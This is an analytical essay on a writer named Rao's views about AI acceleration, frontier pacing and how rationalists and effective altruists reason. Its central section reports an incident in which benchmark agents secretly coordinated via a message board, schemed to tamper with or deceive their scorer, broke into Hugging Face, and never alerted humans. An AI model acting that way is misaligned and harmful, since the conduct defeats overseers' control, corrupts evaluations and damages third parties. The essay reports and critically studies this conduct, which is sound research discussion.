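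Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 argument about training came up earlier, now works at METR but did not work on that report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the report's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. She thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had, based on the models it expected to build. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

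*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after arriving, although electricity and the internet took decades. If the change took only a few years, the history of farming would be a poor guide, because farm workers and their descendants had generations to move into other jobs and governments had time to respond.

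Rao's closest answer is his 2022 reply to Steven Byrnes that the benefits of more thinking level off. In the eukaryote essay, he also stresses that complex cells arose through several innovations and not "a sharp singular threshold-crossing". That is a reasonable warning against expecting a single decisive moment, but it gives no reason why several innovations couldn't arrive quickly once machines were helping to make them.

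Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, gives a more specific reply that would suit Rao. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature", so good ideas would become the scarce resource.

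METR's finding counts against using the pace of earlier technologies as a forecast for AI, though it doesn't rule out progress levelling off. It covers one company and well-specified tasks, and a single doubling doesn't show that each improvement will make the next come faster. Still, Rao needs a reason to think the feedback will fade, and levelling off looks less plausible while progress is speeding up.

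### The accelerationist case for pacing

The same feedback loop is central to a political argument about slowing down. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, reports that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about it. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this is the right focus.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, in one country or worldwide. They say people might want this for many reasons, but their proposals focus on existential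 risk.

Rao came out in favour of pacing on 13 September in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), which the technology publisher O'Reilly reprinted nine days later. Accelerationists want technology to advance faster, and the essay's subtitle explains how pacing could serve that aim: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a saying from military training, where a soldier who reloads carefully will finish sooner than one who rushes and drops the magazine.

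The argument in the subtitle has two premises. The first, that slower development is smoother, seems plausible if companies spend the extra time on work that haste would spoil, such as testing, but a delay alone would not make it smoother. The second, that smoother development is faster in the end, is true only if rushing causes setbacks that lose more time than it saves. For example, an accident might lead governments to shut projects down. If both premises hold, people who want AI to go far should want its leading developers to go more slowly now.

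Nobody has to believe in superintelligence to accept this, so Rao can support pacing and still think that special fears of AI are nonsense. His emphasis has changed since 2021, though, when he wrote that slowing AI to "human institutional speeds" would beg the question of its value altogether. That remark was strictly about how organisations use AI, while pacing concerns how quickly companies develop it, so he could hold both views.

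People who fear catastrophe want a slower pace for a different reason. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi describes supporters who expect so much progress that keeping humanity alive and in control has to come first. They would want a slower pace even if it delayed AI's benefits. Zvi acknowledges that letting some group choose humanity's path is itself a reason to worry.

The two reasons can lead to very different delays. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. An accelerationist could easily accept delays like these, since avoiding one bad accident might save more time than the delays take.

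In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal with China. Rao's argument could justify a delay that long only if rushing would lose even more years.

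## His criticism of how rationalists and effective altruists reason

Rao can support pacing, as people who fear catastrophe do, without trusting the reasoning behind their fear. In 2021 he mostly made fun of how highly they rate intelligence. By 2026 he was writing long essays about how they interpret evidence and handle doubt.

### Clever people and cleverness

In his June 2021 thread, Rao noticed that people tend to use the phrases "smartest people" and "artificial intelligence" together. He suspected something circular, because the people who most believe in AGI also seem convinced they are the smartest people around. His diagnosis was "Clever people overestimating the importance of cleverness in the grand scheme of things."

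Rao thinks clever people notice how well they do in the present civilisation, conclude that history is heading towards ever greater cleverness, and then worry that machines will get there first. He compares this mistake to noticing how well the Earth suits us and concluding that a god made it for us. The anthropic principle offers a plainer explanation, since nobody would be around to wonder on a planet that didn't suit life. Similarly, if civilisation rewarded something else, other people would be on top and would fear some other rival. "Top dogs always fight imaginary gods," he writes. Most talents don't tempt people this way. Rao is good at drawing two-by-two diagrams, for example, but he doesn't worry that somebody will discover one that destroys the world.

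This may be a fair account of why some people find the idea of superintelligence gripping, but it gives little evidence about whether they are right. The anthropic principle makes a god unnecessary because it explains the same fact, that the Earth suits us. Rao's story explains why clever people worry, but not why Go programs overtook professionals so quickly or what training does to an AI. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra bases her case for danger on how developers train models, and the strength of that case doesn't depend on whether the person making it is vain.

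A critic could explain Rao's own view in the same way. Rao jokes in the thread that he isn't one of the smartest people his readers know, so he might have his own reasons to prefer a world where cleverness counts for little.

His point does matter to anyone who can't judge the technical arguments and worries about AI mainly because so many brilliant people do. If those people share a bias, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

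One claim in the thread does bear on whether the argument is true. In an early version of his reply to Byrnes, Rao says that the benefits of more thinking level off, and he cites the sad or unimpressive lives of people with record IQs. But those people were famous for test scores, and each had one body and one ordinary lifetime, so their lives are weak evidence about a program that runs faster than a person and in thousands of copies.

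### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, Rao and the rationalists got a real incident to argue about. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a known weakness in a program to obtain a secret code. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports that the benchmark's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent.

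OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and got into its internal systems. According to Patel, many agents noticed that what they were doing was unethical, but none tried to alert a human.

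The agents were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the hacking. They could have submitted those codes and passed, because OpenAI had not built a check on how they got them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the code by the wrong route.

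Agents that had already seen a code called themselves "poisoned". Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to disguise what they had done, replace the impossible tasks or tamper with the scoring. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents thought the company might have information about the scorer.

### Walter Mitty and the robot priest

Rao used this false belief as the main example in his AI-assisted essay "Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses". The title refers to James Thurber's 1939 story about a mild man who daydreams of adventures during his errands, such as imagining himself as a great surgeon when he passes a hospital. In what Rao calls the Mitty effect, a real but slight cue brings a familiar story to mind, and people mistake details from the story for evidence. For the agents, the cue was the paper's discussion of scoring. From it they imagined a world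 in which a glimpse of a code could permanently ruin an agent and clean records were precious.

Mitty's daydreams end before he does any harm. The agents were skilled enough to break into a company because of theirs.

Rao takes the QT effect from Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Reason". A robot called QT-1, or Cutie, runs a solar power station, refuses to believe that humans built it, and worships the station's energy converter as "the Master". It still runs the station perfectly, because serving the Master happens to require the right maintenance. A system can therefore act competently on a false account of its situation. The agents planned, divided up the work and got into real systems while they were wrong about the scorer, so anyone who judged their theory by their competence would have wrongly believed it.

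The scorer is a better example of the QT effect than of the Mitty effect. Patel says the instructions made clear that agents would fail if they got the code any other way, so the cue wasn't thin. Even an agent that thought there was only a 50% chance that the check existed would have had reason to prepare for it. The agents' mistake was largely to assume that OpenAI had done what its instructions implied. Rao's description fits the agents' later elaborations better than their original inference.

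He is more persuasive when he argues that the agents' words affect what they do. One agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm. Another posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first took this as permission and went ahead, though nothing else had changed. Rao suggests testing how much such language matters by changing only what an agent writes to itself and seeing whether it acts differently. If it does, the words are part of how the agent works, even if they poorly describe what happens inside the model.

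### The people who told the story

Rao finds the same habit in the people who wrote about the incident. Patel called the agents a "civilization". He compared the one that started the message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great, and guessed that the agents had felt they were failing for "a human-subjective-week". Rao thinks such comparisons often begin with something real. Later agents did use what earlier ones had left behind, which is a bit like inheritance. But Patel then gives the agents loyalty, ambition and a sense of time, for which he has no separate evidence. Similarly, saying that an agent "sacrificed itself for its comrades" adds a story to the observation that it used its remaining computation on an experiment that could help only others.

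In an addendum answering other critics, Patel says the important question is whether smarter models with similar incentives could manipulate the training of their successors. He thinks anyone who believes they could should be worried, whatever words they use. He also doubts that people can make sense of such behaviour without words like "intention". This defends "intention" and "collaboration" well, because those words help people predict what agents will do next, but it doesn't justify the subjective week, which doesn't help anyone predict anything.

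Rao's other main target is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom he accuses of fitting the incident into a theory he already had. Mowshowitz (2026) does say in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the events were "exactly what has been predicted", even more so than he had expected, and he calls them "straight up rationalist fiction, except it is real". He also sees in them "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the pull towards resources and control in MIRI's argument.

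Rao objects most to Mowshowitz's use of functional decision theory. Someone who follows this theory chooses as if deciding for every copy of their decision procedure, so identical agents have a reason to cooperate. Rao points out that agents might also cooperate because they had learned teamwork in training, were imitating a role, or expected favours in return.

Rao makes Mowshowitz sound more certain than he was. Mowshowitz preferred the rationalist explanation but didn't ignore the others. He wrote that the agents "directionally" acted as the theory would predict, and in the same sentence mentioned recruitment and peer pressure. In his headings, he described decision theory as "among the reasons" to cooperate and wrote that the agents mostly joined the attack because they wanted the results.

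Rao's sharpest complaint is that an interpreter can credit the agents with good reasoning whether they are right or wrong. If the benchmark had checked for cheating, as the agents assumed, that would have shown how well they reason. It had no such check, but an interpreter can say that a good test *would* have had one, and count the mistake as a sign of good reasoning too. Rao attributes this move to Mowshowitz. Patel certainly makes it, writing that the agents "naturally assumed" any competent version of the benchmark would catch cheats.

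Probability theory rules out counting both outcomes as support. If H is a hypothesis and E a possible result, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

The probability of a hypothesis before a test is an average of its probabilities after each possible result. If finding a piece of evidence would raise the probability, failing to find it must lower it. Rationalists know this rule well and call it conservation of expected evidence. But it applies to one hypothesis at a time. The agents' false belief is at least slight evidence against the claim that they understood their situation, but not against the claim that they would cooperate to cheat, since they did cooperate.

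People who worry about AI also disagreed about how predictable the incident was. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, called it "the most bog-standard possible expectation". He told people reassured by how little damage it did that nobody should feel better about cancer because the first symptom is a mild cough. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She also became more worried, but she began with what she hadn't expected, a habit Rao says the community lacks.

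### The sceptics, and a verdict in between

Rao is just as critical of people who saw the incident only as a security failure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the company neglected basic engineering that would have prevented it. She thinks talk of AI "autonomy or intent" lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products sound powerful.

Rao agrees that the weaknesses were ordinary and the security was embarrassing, but he denies that this makes the agents' organisation ordinary too. Ants lay trails with simple chemicals, yet nobody would call an ant colony finding food a chemical spill. He says the QT effect also applies to security engineers. If better isolation prevents another attack, that will show that isolation works, but not what the agents were doing on the message board.

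He thinks nobody has shown that the agents invented an independent goal. He does think they clearly planned for themselves and, to some degree, organised themselves by assigning work, passing on discoveries and agreeing on signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO".

This seems about right, but the agents' lack of an independent goal is less reassuring than it sounds, since MIRI's argument depends only on persistence. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and 700 of them attacked another company to do so. Rao also reaches his verdict on planning without first asking whether there is anything it is like to be one of these agents, although he had put that question first in his 2022 argument about pseudo-traits.

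Rao has good reason to be cautious about the evidence. METR had far too much material for three people to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Rao notes its warning that the analysing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The investigators themselves also made at least one mistake, taking "PHASEONE" for a stage in a large collective project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

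### Experiments that could decide it

Rao wants researchers to run experiments in which the rival explanations predict different results, instead of asking what the incident resembles. They could remove words like "peer" and "collective" from the agents' messages but keep the facts. They could also describe the other agents as competitors, or vary whether an agent thinks the others are its copies. The decision-theory explanation would look stronger if agents cooperated only with copies, while learned teamwork would be more likely if they cooperated with anyone.

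He thinks the cleanest test is to fix all of OpenAI's security mistakes, then give many agents separate, hard tasks and a safe place to leave messages. If they organise again, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm".

Researchers have begun to study how models treat their copies. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a model plays a game against a copy with the same weights and prompt. Each player gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses one point and the defector gains two.

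Whatever the copy does, a player scores one point more by defecting, so causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends defection. But identical players have the same probability *p* of cooperating. Each one's expected score is

*p*² − *p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*,

which is highest when both always cooperate. After reinforcement learning on such games, the Kimi model favoured causal decision theory *more* than before. So training can change how a model reasons about its copies, and researchers can measure the change. The game is much simpler than a message board with 1,200 agents, but it can separate explanations that the Hugging Face incident leaves tangled together.

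### "EA Safety"

Two and a half weeks after the Mitty essay, Rao extended his criticism from one incident to the whole effective altruism (EA) movement in "EA Safety," subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." He also counts philanthropy, AI governance and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority) as parts of the "EA formation." It has no formal membership, and he thinks arguments about who belongs soon become pointless.

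Rao thinks most of the aims of rationalists and effective altruists are good. He objects that they reason about morality abstractly, with little evidence, and then feel strongly obliged to act on their conclusions. He also thinks they handle uncertainty within a model well but are bad at considering whether the model itself might be wrong.

A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety might multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the number of lives at stake, including future ones. If she wonders whether the chance is 60 or 80 per cent, her uncertainty is within the model. She is uncertain about the model itself if she wonders whether to count people who may never exist, or whether to decide by calculation at all. Rao thinks rationalists and effective altruists seem modest because they state probabilities, but leave such premises unquestioned. People from another culture, or with practical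 experience, may see something the calculation can't represent. Rationalists and effective altruists tend to respond by trying to improve the analysis, but Rao thinks they should apply the method to fewer things.

No rationalist or effective altruist seems to have published a direct reply to "EA Safety", but members of both movements had answered similar charges before. A common answer is that people's final probability should include the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Suppose someone gives an argument a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent if it is sound and 1 per cent if it is not. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 30 per cent.

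That is a reasonable way to allow for a faulty argument, but it doesn't fully answer Rao, because it turns doubt about the model into another number in a larger model. Some effective altruists also divide their confidence among rival moral theories, but they need a common scale to combine the results, and Rao says that real pluralism begins where there isn't one. The donor still has to send her money somewhere, though, even if she refuses to compare the options. Rao's point is stronger when one group uses its calculation to decide for everybody else.

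Effective altruists have also questioned their premises more than Rao allows. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supported expanding AI safety as a field. But he wanted the arguments "much more sussed out" before he would feel comfortable urging people to leave other good work for it. Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, wrote in *The Precipice* that the case for existential risk from AI was the most speculative of the major risks the book covers.

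These examples count against the claim that the formation can't doubt its own framework, but they support the claim that it acts strongly anyway. The arguments Garfinkel found inadequate had already shifted millions of dollars and many careers. Ord still put the risk from AI at one in ten this century, higher than any other he considered. Acting on a speculative argument can be sensible when the stakes are high enough, but the decision then depends heavily on who judges the stakes.

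Rao's category is also so broad that the charge of "low-empiricism" fits some of its members much better than others. It includes both MIRI and people at companies trying to build superintelligence. Alexander celebrated the pacing letter, while MIRI's Nate Soares dismissed it as too little, too late. METR also seems to belong in the category, and Rao's essay on the Hugging Face incident relies heavily on METR's evidence and its frankness about its limits.

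Rao's worry about power doesn't depend on all rationalists and effective altruists reasoning badly. Even people who reason well need somebody to check them when they gain influence over a technology that affects everyone. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, shares some of this concern. He thinks effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, but his remedy, unlike Rao's, is for humanists to lead the opposition.

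The Trump administration was also attacking the movement, on different grounds, in the month Rao's essay appeared. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the administration accused effective altruists of promoting AI "doom", and that critics called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Rao can't easily join that attack, because he had himself just come out in favor of pacing. He also accepts that the rationalists' theory may lead to excellent safety policy even if parts of it are wrong, much as Cutie's religion kept the power station running.
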